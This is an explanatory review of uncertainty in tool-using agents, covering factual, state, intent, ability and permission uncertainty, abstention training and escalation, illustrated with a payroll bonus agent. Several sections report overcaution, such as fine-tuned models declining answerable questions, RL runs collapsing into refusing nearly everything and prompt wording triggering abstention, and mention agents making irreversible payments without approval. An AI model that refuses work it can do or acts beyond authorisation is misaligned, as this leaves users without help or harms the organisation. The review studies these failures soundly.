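# Kinds of uncertainty that should trigger escalation in tool-using agents

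## Five kinds of uncertainty an agent can face

A tool-using agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, which are programs that read or change something outside the conversation, such as a database query, an email client or a payment system. A language model without tools produces only text. In an example from *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a language model can explain how to book a flight, while an agent can go through the airline's website, fill in the forms and complete the purchase.

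Agents regularly face uncertainty, which here means that their information leaves open which step is correct and implies nothing about what a model experiences. An uncertain agent can act on its best guess, look something up, ask the user, or escalate, which means stopping before the next action and passing the question or decision to a person. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) uses the term "assistance gate" for a point in a workflow where the system stops until it receives clarification, confirmation or some other input. An agent that never stops for input will eventually make a serious mistake, but stopping every time leaves people doing the work the agent was meant to do for them.

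Chat models face fewer kinds of uncertainty than agents do. When a chat model lacks a fact, it can say "I don't know", which is a form of abstention (declining to answer or act because doing so would not be justified) that developers can train. An agent can also be unsure whether a payment has already gone out, or whether the person requesting it is authorized to order it. "I don't know" is a poor response to most of these doubts, because the agent can usually get the answer by checking a system or asking someone.

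### Why a wrong action differs from a wrong answer

A reader can check a wrong answer before relying on it. By the time anyone reads about a wrong action, it has already changed something, and much then depends on whether anyone can change it back. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, sort an agent's moves with this in mind: asking the user, searching without changing anything, making a change that someone can reverse, and making a change that nobody can. They score each possible move as

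expected utility = P(success) − λ · (interaction cost) − η · P(critical error)

where λ and η are weights, and a critical error means that the environment accepts an irreversible action without the required authorisation. The separate penalty matters. An agent might send the right amount to the right account, and so complete its task, and still have committed a critical error because nobody had approved the payment.

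In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of 120 papers, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) contrast opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong recipient. The two mistakes may be equally likely, but the file is easy to close and the email may be impossible to recall. Lin, Lan and colleagues therefore distinguish the risk of failure from the "intervention advantage", a quantity from earlier work defined as the expected utility of intervening now minus that of letting the agent continue. A high risk of a harmless error may not justify interrupting a person.

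An agent can also be uncertain whether a sequence of actions will succeed. If it has a 2% chance of failing at each step and cannot repair a failure, it completes a 20-step task only about 67% of the time (0.98 to the power of 20). Real steps depend on one another, so confidence in each one is a weak guide to whether the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps whose success depends on the same coin flip. A confidence of 1/2 is exactly right for each step, and multiplying the two gives 1/4. But the true chance of completing both is 1/2 if both need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

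A long sequence of steps can also lead the agent away from the user's original request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists planning steps, retrieved documents, tool outputs, delegation to other agents and model-generated arguments as things that may come between a request and the resulting action. The user can therefore approve the request without seeing the action it leads to.

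### One test for telling the kinds apart

Suppose a company's payroll agent can read employee records, search tax guidance, run calculations and submit payments. A user types, "Give Sarah the retention bonus before payroll closes." (A retention bonus is a payment to an employee for staying until an agreed date.) The agent might be unsure of at least five things, which we can tell apart by asking what would settle each doubt and who or what holds the answer.

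The agent may not know the tax rule, for instance whether the employer must withhold tax on such a bonus at a flat rate or treat it as ordinary salary. This kind of uncertainty is missing factual knowledge. The rule existed before the request and is the same for every employer in the country, so the agent can look it up in a reference source. The user may well know less about it than the agent does.

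State uncertainty means that the agent does not know a current fact about the system it is working in, such as whether Sarah's bonus went out last month. The agent resolves it by verification, a check that reads the state of the world without changing it. Here that means looking in the payroll ledger, because tax guidance cannot show whether the bonus was paid. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of uncertainty in its formal definition of an agent. Its model divides the environment into the agent's log of past messages and tool calls, which the agent can read in full, and the system's database, which the agent sees only through the tool calls it chooses to make. Some state uncertainty is therefore normal for an agent. The answers can also become outdated, since a colleague might pay the bonus by hand between the agent's check and its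 payment.

Intent uncertainty arises when a request fits several goals and only the user can say which one is meant. The remedy is to ask the user for clarification. Suppose a request concerns Sarah's retention agreement, and two employees are called Sarah. Checking the records may resolve the doubt if only one of them has such an agreement. If both do, further searching won't reveal which Sarah the user meant.

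Ability uncertainty means that the agent does not know whether it can carry out the task correctly with its skills and tools. Suppose the agent knows which Sarah is meant, has the rule and has checked the ledger, but this Sarah changed her hours twice and took unpaid leave, so her bonus must be pro rata (scaled to the share of the period she worked). A trial would help, such as recomputing 50 past bonuses for which payroll has the correct amounts on file, and so would a track record on similar cases, but a clearer request would not. Unlike the evidence for the other kinds of uncertainty, this evidence is a rate. If the agent gets 47 of the 50 right, somebody still has to decide whether that is good enough for this payment.

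Finally, the user may not have the authority to approve bonuses. Permission uncertainty is uncertainty about whether someone with the right authority has approved the action. The person who holds that authority can settle the question, and may be a finance director who has never heard of the request. The user's confidence is not evidence of approval. Neither is the payment tool's acceptance of the agent's call, which shows only that the software allows it.

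Intent and permission are easy to confuse because both seem to concern what the user asked for. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes expressed intent, which is the request as the user stated it, from inferred intent, which is the system's interpretation of that request, and authorised intent, which is the part of the inferred request that the applicable policies allow. An agent faces intent uncertainty when it is unsure how to interpret the request, and permission uncertainty when it is unsure how much of its interpretation the policies allow. The policies may disallow a request even when its meaning is clear.

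These kinds of uncertainty are not always distinct. If the company has a written rule that department heads may approve bonuses up to a certain sum, the agent can settle the permission question by reading it, much as it would check the ledger. The answer still comes from the people with authority, who gave it in advance. If the rule doesn't cover the case, somebody has to decide. A question can also change kind as the agent works on it. If the tax guidance turns out to offer employers a choice between two methods, a factual question becomes one for whoever sets payroll policy. Some questions also have to be settled before others, since the agent cannot check whether "the bonus" has gone out until it knows whose bonus to look for.

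When an agent needs to ask a person depends on the kind of uncertainty it faces. If it is unsure about intent, or about permission that nobody has written down, it needs to ask from the start. If it is unsure about a fact, the current state or its own ability, it needs to ask only when looking up the fact, checking the state or trying the task is impossible, gives no clear result or takes more effort than asking. Even then, the right person to ask may not be the user.

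### The older division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Research on uncertainty in machine learning mostly starts from a division into two. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise or ambiguity in the problem itself, which no further data would remove, like the outcome of a fair coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or computation could in principle reduce it. The standard formula imagines a collection of models, each with its own parameters θ, that all fit the training data. For an input x and an output y it gives

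H(y | x) = average over θ of H(y | x, θ) + I(y; θ | x)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the models' individual predictions, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, the mutual information between output and parameters, measures how much the models disagree, which counts as epistemic uncertainty. For a coin flip, the uncertainty is all aleatoric if every model gives heads a 50% chance, and all epistemic if half the models are certain of heads and half are certain of tails.

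The division has some practical value for agents because, as Lin and colleagues point out, ambiguity in a request calls for a clarifying question, while ignorance of a fact calls for retrieval or deferring to someone else. But they also explain that the formula is hard to apply to a language model, because a deployed model is a single set of parameters. With only one model there can be no disagreement, so the epistemic term is zero by construction and all uncertainty, including ignorance, counts as aleatoric. Researchers work around this with substitutes, such as small ensembles of fine-tuned variants.

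Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the two terms do not have stable meanings. They list seven schools of thought whose principles conflict. In their example, a learner must predict a yes-or-no outcome and has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one in which yes is certain and one in which no is certain. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between models, but close to its minimum if it is defined by how many models remain plausible, since only two are left. They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which estimates of the two quantities, across a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Correlations that high make it unlikely that the estimates measure two separate things.

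Their objection about interaction matters most for agents. Nothing in the wording of the request about Sarah shows which of the two employees the user means, and better training would not help the model tell. By the usual definition, the uncertainty is therefore aleatoric. But the agent can remove it by asking the user a one-line question, which makes it reducible and so epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues adopt the conclusion that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen reached in 2009 for engineering models, that the labels depend only on which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce. Later usage supports this view. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, apply the label "aleatoric" to a mutual-information term, which the classical formula counts as epistemic, because in their system the disagreement is between readings of the user's goal.

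Kirchhof and colleagues propose studying underspecification instead of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and they describe two forms of it. In the first, the task is unclear, so the model's prediction is a blend of what it would do under each possible task, weighted by how likely each task is. If a request could refer to either of two Sarahs, and the model gives them 60% and 40%, it will look unsure of its action even though it would be completely confident if it knew which Sarah the user meant. In the second, the task is clear but some context is missing. For example, "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries. Min and colleagues (2020) found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a dataset of Google queries. More training on facts cannot remove either form, because the user has left out information the model needs.

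The critique has limits, some of which Kirchhof and colleagues concede. The old terms still convey a rough idea quickly and help in deciding which data to train on, and another program can act on a plain number more easily than on a paragraph. Their argument is also about conversations. It covers what the user left out and what retrieval can add, but not whether the user was entitled to make the request.

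Oh and colleagues argue that most researchers prompt a language model once and measure the uncertainty of its output. An agent, however, keeps receiving new information, some of which its own actions produce. They define the uncertainty of a whole run as the sum of the uncertainty in the task and the user's first query and, for every turn, the uncertainty of the agent's action and of the observation it gets back from a user or tool. Older methods are special cases that leave out most of these terms.

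They also ran a pilot test on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with the models GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. They averaged three common signals over each run (two computed from token probabilities, and the confidence the agent stated in words) and measured how well each distinguished failed runs from successful ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the twelve results ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. In the telecom tasks, measured uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. In experiments on four models, Lin and colleagues similarly found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline based only on the number of steps the agent had taken.

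These studies are small, and newer models may do better. The studies also do not rule out a signal aimed at one particular kind of doubt. But they are evidence against using a single confidence score to trigger escalation, and Oh and colleagues give a reason why such a score would mislead. High uncertainty about an action may mean that the agent does not know what to do, or that several actions are equally good. For example, the payroll agent could start by opening the employee record or by looking up the payroll deadline. A measure of spread would rate this choice as uncertain, even though the agent would have no need to ask anyone about it.

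### Which sources researchers have studied

Lin and colleagues sort the 120 papers in their survey by the source of uncertainty each one addresses, using five labels. Two are the classical kinds, aleatoric uncertainty (such as an underspecified instruction) and epistemic uncertainty (such as an outdated fact). The other three are specific to agents: unreliable tools or a partly hidden environment, errors that accumulate over a run, and false consensus among several agents. They acknowledge that the labels overlap, but keep them in one list partly because each leads to a different response. An ambiguous instruction calls for clarification, an unreliable tool for verification, and an accumulating error for replanning or rollback. This reasoning is similar to asking what would resolve the uncertainty.

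Of the 120 papers, 32 have no source label. Most of those are benchmarks or analyses that do not assume a particular source. The other 88 have 136 labels in total, and only 12 papers address uncertainty that passes between agents.

None of the five labels covers permission or the agent's own ability, though the survey discusses both elsewhere. Lin and colleagues mention permission boundaries as something a "shield" (a monitor that blocks actions forbidden by a formal rule) can enforce. This works when somebody can write the rule in advance, but it doesn't address what an agent should do when nobody has. The survey treats ability as the quantity researchers try to estimate, the probability that a run will succeed, rather than as one source of uncertainty among others. A low estimate could therefore mean either that the agent is bad at the task or that it is missing a fact it could look up.

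Research on a subject may exist even where the label is missing. The survey took its search terms from its own categories, and Lin and colleagues warn that other fields may use different words. For example, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* both discuss permission at length, as a matter of access control and security.

The table matches six published classifications to the five kinds of uncertainty. This matching is an interpretation that none of the works proposes, and some placements are debatable.

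| Classification | Its categories, with the nearest of the five kinds | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| The classical division | Epistemic: missing knowledge. Aleatoric: intent | State could fall under either label, and permission under neither |
| Kirchhof and colleagues | Unclear task: intent. Missing context: intent or state | The user may not have the missing context; ability and permission are absent |
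| Oh and colleagues | Initial query: intent. Observation: state. Action: any of the five | High action uncertainty may only mean that several actions are good |
| Lin and colleagues | Aleatoric: intent. Epistemic: missing knowledge. Tool or environment: state | Accumulated and inter-agent uncertainty describe how doubt spreads and match no kind; ability and permission have no label |
| Li and colleagues | User-side: intent. World-side: state, missing knowledge and written permission | Policy counts as a fact to look up, so an approval that nobody has yet given has no place |
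| *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* | Expressed against inferred intent: intent. Inferred against authorised intent: permission | Missing knowledge, state and ability lie outside its scope |

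## Missing factual knowledge, and how models are trained to abstain

Missing factual knowledge takes the same form in a chat model and an agent. Either can lack the current rule on withholding tax from a retention bonus, because the rule was rare in its training text or changed after training ended, and produce a fluent wrong answer instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common grading practice encourages this. If a test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know", so training towards such tests teaches a model to guess. Abstention training tries to reverse the incentive by using fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to reward a model for answering "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer.

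### Fine-tuning on known and unknown questions

The simplest method turns the model's own mistakes into training data. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Purging the Gray Zone*. Developers have the model answer a set of questions and compare its responses with reference answers. Questions it got right count as "known" and keep their correct answers. Questions it got wrong count as "unknown", and the developers replace their answers with "I don't know". They then fine-tune the model on the relabelled set, which makes the correct answer more likely for known questions and "I don't know" more likely for unknown ones. They hope the model learns what distinguishes the two groups and applies it to new questions.

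The labels record how the model performed, which is only a proxy for what it knows. A lucky guess puts an unknown question in the known group, and a correct answer in the wrong format can put a known question in the unknown group. The labels also depend on how many answers the developers sample. For its fine-tuned baseline, *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sampled 256 responses per question and marked the question unknown only if none was correct. Under this rule, a question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time has a 92% chance of being marked known. With a single sample, the chance would be 1%. The sampling rule therefore always sets a threshold for what counts as known, and that threshold does not depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

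### Rewards and the break-even point

Reinforcement learning can make that cost explicit. The developers let the model try each question, score the result and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the version that Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call Reinforced Hesitation, a correct answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, then answering earns on average

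p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−L) = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining always earns 0, so answering pays only when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which means

p > L / (1 + L)

With L = 1 the threshold is 1/2, and with L = 3 it is 3/4. A model with a 70% chance of being right should therefore answer when L = 1, where it scores 0.4 on average, and abstain when L = 3, where answering would score −0.2 on average. With L = 0, the grading that Kalai and colleagues criticised, the threshold is zero, and a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. For a model that is right with probability p, the break-even penalty is p/(1 − p). Researchers often call this decision rule Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a classifier should reject an input.

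A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose L = 3 and a group of four contains two correct answers, one wrong answer and one abstention. The rewards are 1, 1, −3 and 0, which average −0.25. The abstention scores 0.25 above the average, so training makes it more likely. This fits the rule, because only two of the three attempted answers were correct, which is below the 75% threshold for answering.

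Pan and colleagues object that L = 1, a common choice, fixes the threshold at 0.5 for every question. Their method, TIAR, adds 1 − 2p̂ to the score of each abstention after GRPO has compared the group, where p̂ is the share of attempts that were correct. The extra term is negative on easy questions, which discourages abstaining, and positive on hard ones, which encourages it. But the term is zero at p̂ = 0.5, so TIAR changes how strongly training pushes the model away from the break-even point on either side without moving the point itself.

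### Collapse into constant abstention

Chow's rule applies to one question at a time, but training adjusts one set of parameters for every question, and the result can be far from the rule. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this in *Honesty Is a Race* on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Before training, 70.1% of the model's sampled answers were correct, which gives a break-even penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps at four penalties around that value and measured how often it abstained on 500 new problems. Before training, it had abstained on 2% of them.

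| Penalty for an error | Chance of being right that answering requires | Runs | Share of problems the model declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of break-even) | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 (0.8 times) | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times) | 0.75 | 1 | about 6% |
| 9.38 (four times) | 0.90 | 2 | at least 99% in both |

At the highest penalty, the trained models declined even the problems that the original model had solved in all eight samples. Eight successes do not prove a success rate above 90%, but many of these problems must have had a rate well above that, and a model following Chow's rule would have answered those. At penalties below break-even, the models made the opposite error and kept answering most of the problems on which their success rate was too low to justify an answer. In both cases, the models behaved almost as if they were making a single decision for the whole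 set of problems.

If only starting accuracy mattered, the run at 1.25 times break-even should have collapsed too, because 70% is below the required 75%. The model kept answering because its accuracy on the problems it attempted rose past 75% within 40 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between a model's attempts getting better and its attempts dying out. At four times break-even, accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before the models stopped answering. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a similar split on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 and fell to 10% by step 300, while with a penalty of 20 the model eventually abstained on everything.

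Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an account of why a collapsed model tends to stay collapsed. Suppose a number v sets the model's probability of answering a question, through a function σ(v) that rises from 0 to 1. Let q be its chance of being right and v₀ the value of v before training. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model, and call it a KL anchor. The training push on v is then

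σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · [(1 + L)q − L − β(v − v₀)]

In the square brackets, the first term is the average reward for answering and the last is the anchor's pull back towards the original behaviour. The factor in front multiplies both, and it falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. So as answers become rare, both the reward signal and the anchor that should have prevented the drift shrink towards zero.

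This alone would do little harm if every question had its own v. Che and colleagues prove that the model would then stop answering the questions it usually gets wrong and keep answering the others. Collapse also requires that answering everything loses points on average, and that the questions share parameters, so that losses on hard questions also lower the probability of answering easy ones. A collapse looks like steady improvement on the training curve, because average reward starts below zero and climbs towards zero as the model stops answering.

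They tested the account on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a mixture of easy questions, which it mostly knew, and hard questions, which it mostly didn't. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. The model still had the knowledge, since it was right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. In a control, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that training on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones.

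The result is limited in scope. Che and colleagues built the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, used one family of models, and had the model choose between answering and refusing in its first word. In their single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, answering collapsed by step 10 but recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Their account was not based on the GSM8K runs, but it also fits those at the highest penalty, where average accuracy was 70%, far below the required 90%.

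They identify another fault in standard GRPO, which divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. In a group of eight responses where seven abstain and one answers, with L = 9, a wrong answer scores 7.9 points below the group average and a right one scores 0.9 above it. Dividing by the spread turns these into −2.65 and +2.65. A wrong answer then counts as much as a right one, as though L were 1, and the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Bottman and Oblomkov left out the division, so it cannot explain the collapse they saw.

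Che and colleagues propose a fix in which the model answers every question during training and reports a confidence c. The report earns 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Correct answers need a separate reward, because a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence would otherwise get full marks. The model abstains only once deployed, when developers apply a confidence threshold. In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, the share of questions that cleared the threshold rose from 47% to around 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. This design is useful for agents because the same confidence report can be checked against a lenient threshold for a draft and a strict one for a payment. But the experimenters used a separate classifier to read the confidence from the model's internal activations, and did not test whether the model can state it reliably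 in words. Mohamadi and colleagues compared Reinforced Hesitation with a model trained to state its confidence, and found that direct training on abstention scored higher whenever errors carried a penalty.

### Abstaining more without telling questions apart better

Even without a collapse, a model may abstain more often either because it has become better at recognising questions it can't answer or because it declines more questions of every kind. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) separates these explanations with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The answers to 700 are in a collection of wiki pages that the models can search. The other 300 concern features that the wiki documented only after the collection's cut-off date of 31 March 2025, so the answers should not be in the collection or, in most cases, in the model's training data.

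Three of the models that Thakur and colleagues tested had been fine-tuned to abstain. All three declined more of the unanswerable questions than their base models did, but also attempted fewer of the answerable ones. The clearest case was Trust-Align 3B, which correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of answerable ones. Out of 1,000 questions, that is about 268 correct refusals and 395 answerable questions not attempted. Missing evidence can account for few of those 395, because the search tool returned the relevant passage for 91% of answerable questions. On a plot of attempts against correct abstentions, the fine-tuned models fell on or near the same trade-off curve as the others, so fine-tuning had not improved the trade-off itself. Three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters are a small sample, but the result shows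 why an abstention rate should be reported with an attempt rate.

The wording of a prompt can also cause models to abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models true-or-false logic questions that all had definite answers, then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model wrote that it would use the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. The extra option made little difference on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

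When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and asked the declined questions again, the models got about 66% right. They take this as evidence that the models could answer after all, but guessing would get 50%, so a model could score 66% by solving about a third of the questions and guessing the rest. Such a model should have answered these questions at L = 1, but at L = 3 it would have been right, on average, to decline them. The result with the irrelevant word is better evidence for their claim, because it shows that the mere presence of another option can trigger an abstention.

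*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compares how wording and stakes affect abstention. Moon told 12 versions of small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was correct, so poor self-knowledge cannot fully explain the result. Larger models may do better. Moon notes that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than they would have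 by always abstaining.

An instruction such as "stop if you are less than 90% sure" may therefore change how often an agent stops without making its stops depend on the 90% threshold.

### Evidence that training can improve discrimination

Reinforced Hesitation provides the best evidence on the other side. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With L = 1, the model learned to abstain on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its overall error rate fell from 15% to below 2%. If training had only made the model more reluctant to answer, it would have abstained on hard and easy puzzles at similar rates.

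They repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems. Raising the penalty L from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems, while abstention rose from almost nothing to 34.4%. Accuracy on the problems the model answered rose from 88.6% to 95.8%, whereas declining problems at random would have left it unchanged. However, correct answers fell from about 89% of all problems to 63%. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell to 6.25% and correct answers fell only to 87.6%. Some of this gain may reflect better problem-solving, and the results come from the validation problems that the experimenters also used to choose which version of each model to keep. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain unless the model had some ability to tell which problems it could solve.

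Better labels for which questions a model can answer also help. To remove lucky guesses, An and colleagues train a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to separate known from unknown questions, then fine-tune only on the quarter of the data farthest from the dividing line. Their measure combines keeping correct answers to known questions with declining unknown ones, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trivia questions, their method scored 77.1 on new trivia questions and 64.0 on real search queries, compared with 74.4 and 58.7 for R-Tuning, a 2024 method that labels questions by accuracy alone.

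The choice of training signal matters more when questions come from a new source than when they resemble the training data. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) trained models on fill-in-the-blank facts and tested them on trivia. A Llama model answered 68.4% of the trivia questions correctly before R-Tuning and 26.3% after it, largely because it refused questions needlessly. Their method samples ten answers, groups them by meaning, and rewards the model for marking an answer "sure" if at least half the samples agree with it and "unsure" otherwise. A model trained with this reward answered 61.7% correctly and had a combined score of 70.8, against 49.5 for R-Tuning. On questions like those in training, however, R-Tuning had the better combined score, 79.0 against 74.3. Because a model can repeat the same wrong answer across samples, An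 and Xu also add a reward for being correct.

The gains from TIAR are smaller. On AbstentionBench, which tests several kinds of unanswerable question, Pan and colleagues' adjustment beat the plain reward on 17 of 31 datasets and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.6% against 72.7%. Those figures come from a single training run, and 17 of 31 is close to what chance would give.

These studies are good evidence that abstention training can make models better at telling which questions they can answer, and not just more reluctant to answer. They also show that this improvement depends on details such as the size of the penalty and how closely the training questions resemble those the model is later asked. The models are small by current standards, and results at 8 billion parameters may not hold for much larger ones.

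### What an agent should do about a missing fact

These rewards leave out an agent's option of looking the fact up. Suppose L = 3 and the payroll agent has a 70% chance of being right about the tax rule. Answering from memory scores −0.2 on average, and abstaining scores 0. If reading the official guidance raises the agent's chance of being right to 95%, answering scores 0.8 on average, minus any penalty for searching. An agent with a low chance of being right therefore has reason to search before it abstains.

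Searching also makes it easier for a model to notice that an answer is missing. Across the 40 model configurations in DeclineCraft, correct abstention averaged 17.1% without search and 56.4% after one search, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 24.3% to 68.5%. When Thakur and colleagues let the models request up to two more rounds of search, correct abstention fell to 46.4% and accuracy barely changed, at 69.3%. In one example, a model correctly declined a question about a new creature, the Sulfur Cube, after one search. After searching further, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The experiment does not show which part of the longer procedure caused the drop, but the example suggests that a model may answer from a passage about something similar. A payroll agent could make the same mistake by applying guidance on ordinary salary to a retention bonus.

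Another error in DeclineCraft was to treat missing information as proof that something does not exist. When asked about copper horse armour, which was missing from the searchable pages, one model replied that no such item existed and so it gave no protection. Similarly, if the agent finds no special rule for retention bonuses in last year's tax guide, it cannot conclude that none exists this year.

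Sometimes a search doesn't answer the question, because the guidance doesn't cover it or two official pages conflict. The agent should then escalate if its next action depends on the answer. If the user only wants to know when payroll closes, the agent can reply and leave the tax question unresolved. If the agent has to calculate the amount to withhold, and the possible rules give different amounts, it should escalate before paying. Mohamadi and colleagues show that an abstention can be a useful signal to pass a question on. They sent each logic puzzle first to the most cautious model and, whenever a model abstained, on to a less cautious one, and reached 88.1% accuracy with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. Another attempt may solve a logic puzzle, but a tax rule that none of the models has seen needs a better source, such as the company's tax adviser.

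## Unknown environment state

A tax adviser can settle the tax rule, but not whether Sarah's bonus has already gone out.

### Partial observability and belief

Researchers call a system partially observable when, like the payroll database, it is visible to the agent only in part. The agent has to infer whatever its queries have not returned. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, write the agent's belief about the state as

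b_t(s_t) = P(s_t | h_t)

Here s_t is the true state at step t, and h_t is the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far. The belief b_t gives the probability of each possible state given that history. A language model has no explicit list of these probabilities, so its belief is implicit in what it does next.

Each observation should update the belief. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody has already paid the bonus, and that the ledger leaves out 5% of paid bonuses because some entries appear late. The agent looks and finds no payment. The chance that the bonus went out should then fall to

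(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.0055

or about 0.55%. The agent becomes unreliable when its belief no longer matches the true state and it keeps acting on that belief.

### Four sources of state uncertainty

The simplest source of uncertainty about the environment is a value the agent has never read. For example, an agent asked to make a payment may not know whether someone has already made it. Querying the ledger usually settles this, but not if the agent has no tool that reads the record, or if nobody recorded the payment, perhaps because a manager paid by cheque. The agent then needs to ask a person who can see the record or who remembers the payment.

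A value the agent read earlier may also have changed, and the old result in the agent's log looks the same as a fresh one. Reading the value again just before paying leaves less time for it to change, but it can still change before the payment goes through. Some systems prevent this by accepting an action only if the record hasn't changed since the agent read it. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) call a failure of this check a stale conflict. If the record keeps changing, somebody else is probably working on the same payment, and the agent should find out who before it acts.

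The third source is a tool result that does not show whether an action worked. The agent may send a payment and get a timeout error, though the bank may already have the instruction. Or the system may report success after creating the payment without its tax entry. The agent has to check for the intended effect, in this case a payment to the right Sarah, for the right amount, under the reference the agent sent. If the outcome is still unclear after entries have had time to appear, the agent should ask someone with access to the bank account to check, and should not pay again in the meantime.

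Finally, two records may disagree. The ledger shows the bonus as unpaid, while the bank statement shows a transfer of the same amount. Rereading them won't resolve the conflict. The agent needs the company's rule on which record takes precedence, or a third record that explains the difference, such as a notice that the bank returned the transfer. Without either, the agent should hand the decision to whoever is responsible for the accounts and include both entries and their dates.

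### When a lookup is worth making

The value of a lookup is the expected cost of the agent's best option without it, minus the expected cost with it. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that somebody has already paid the bonus, and a duplicate payment costs the company $2,000, including unrecovered money and corrected tax filings. One lookup costs $1 in computing and delay. Asking a payroll officer, who can always find out, costs $20 of the officer's time.

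| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pay at once | 0.10 × $2,000 = $200 |
| Ask the officer | $20 |
| Look in a complete ledger, then pay only if the bonus is unpaid | $1 |

The $1 lookup saves $19, because the best option without it costs $20. An agent that would otherwise pay at once should look whenever the chance of a duplicate $2,000 payment is above 0.05% ($1/$2,000), so almost any real doubt about a payment of this size justifies a lookup.

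If the ledger is less reliable, the agent may need to ask even after checking it. Asking costs as much as a 1% chance of a duplicate payment, so the agent should pay only if the probability of a duplicate is below 1% after the lookup. With a ledger that misses 5% of payments, that probability falls to 0.55%, and the agent can pay. With one that misses 20%, it falls only to 2.2%. The expected cost of paying is then about $43, which is more than the cost of asking, so the agent should ask.

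Now suppose the lookup times out. If timeouts are equally likely whether or not the bonus went out, the belief stays at 10%, and paying still has an expected cost of $200. An agent that treats the missing reply as "no payment found" would overlook that cost.

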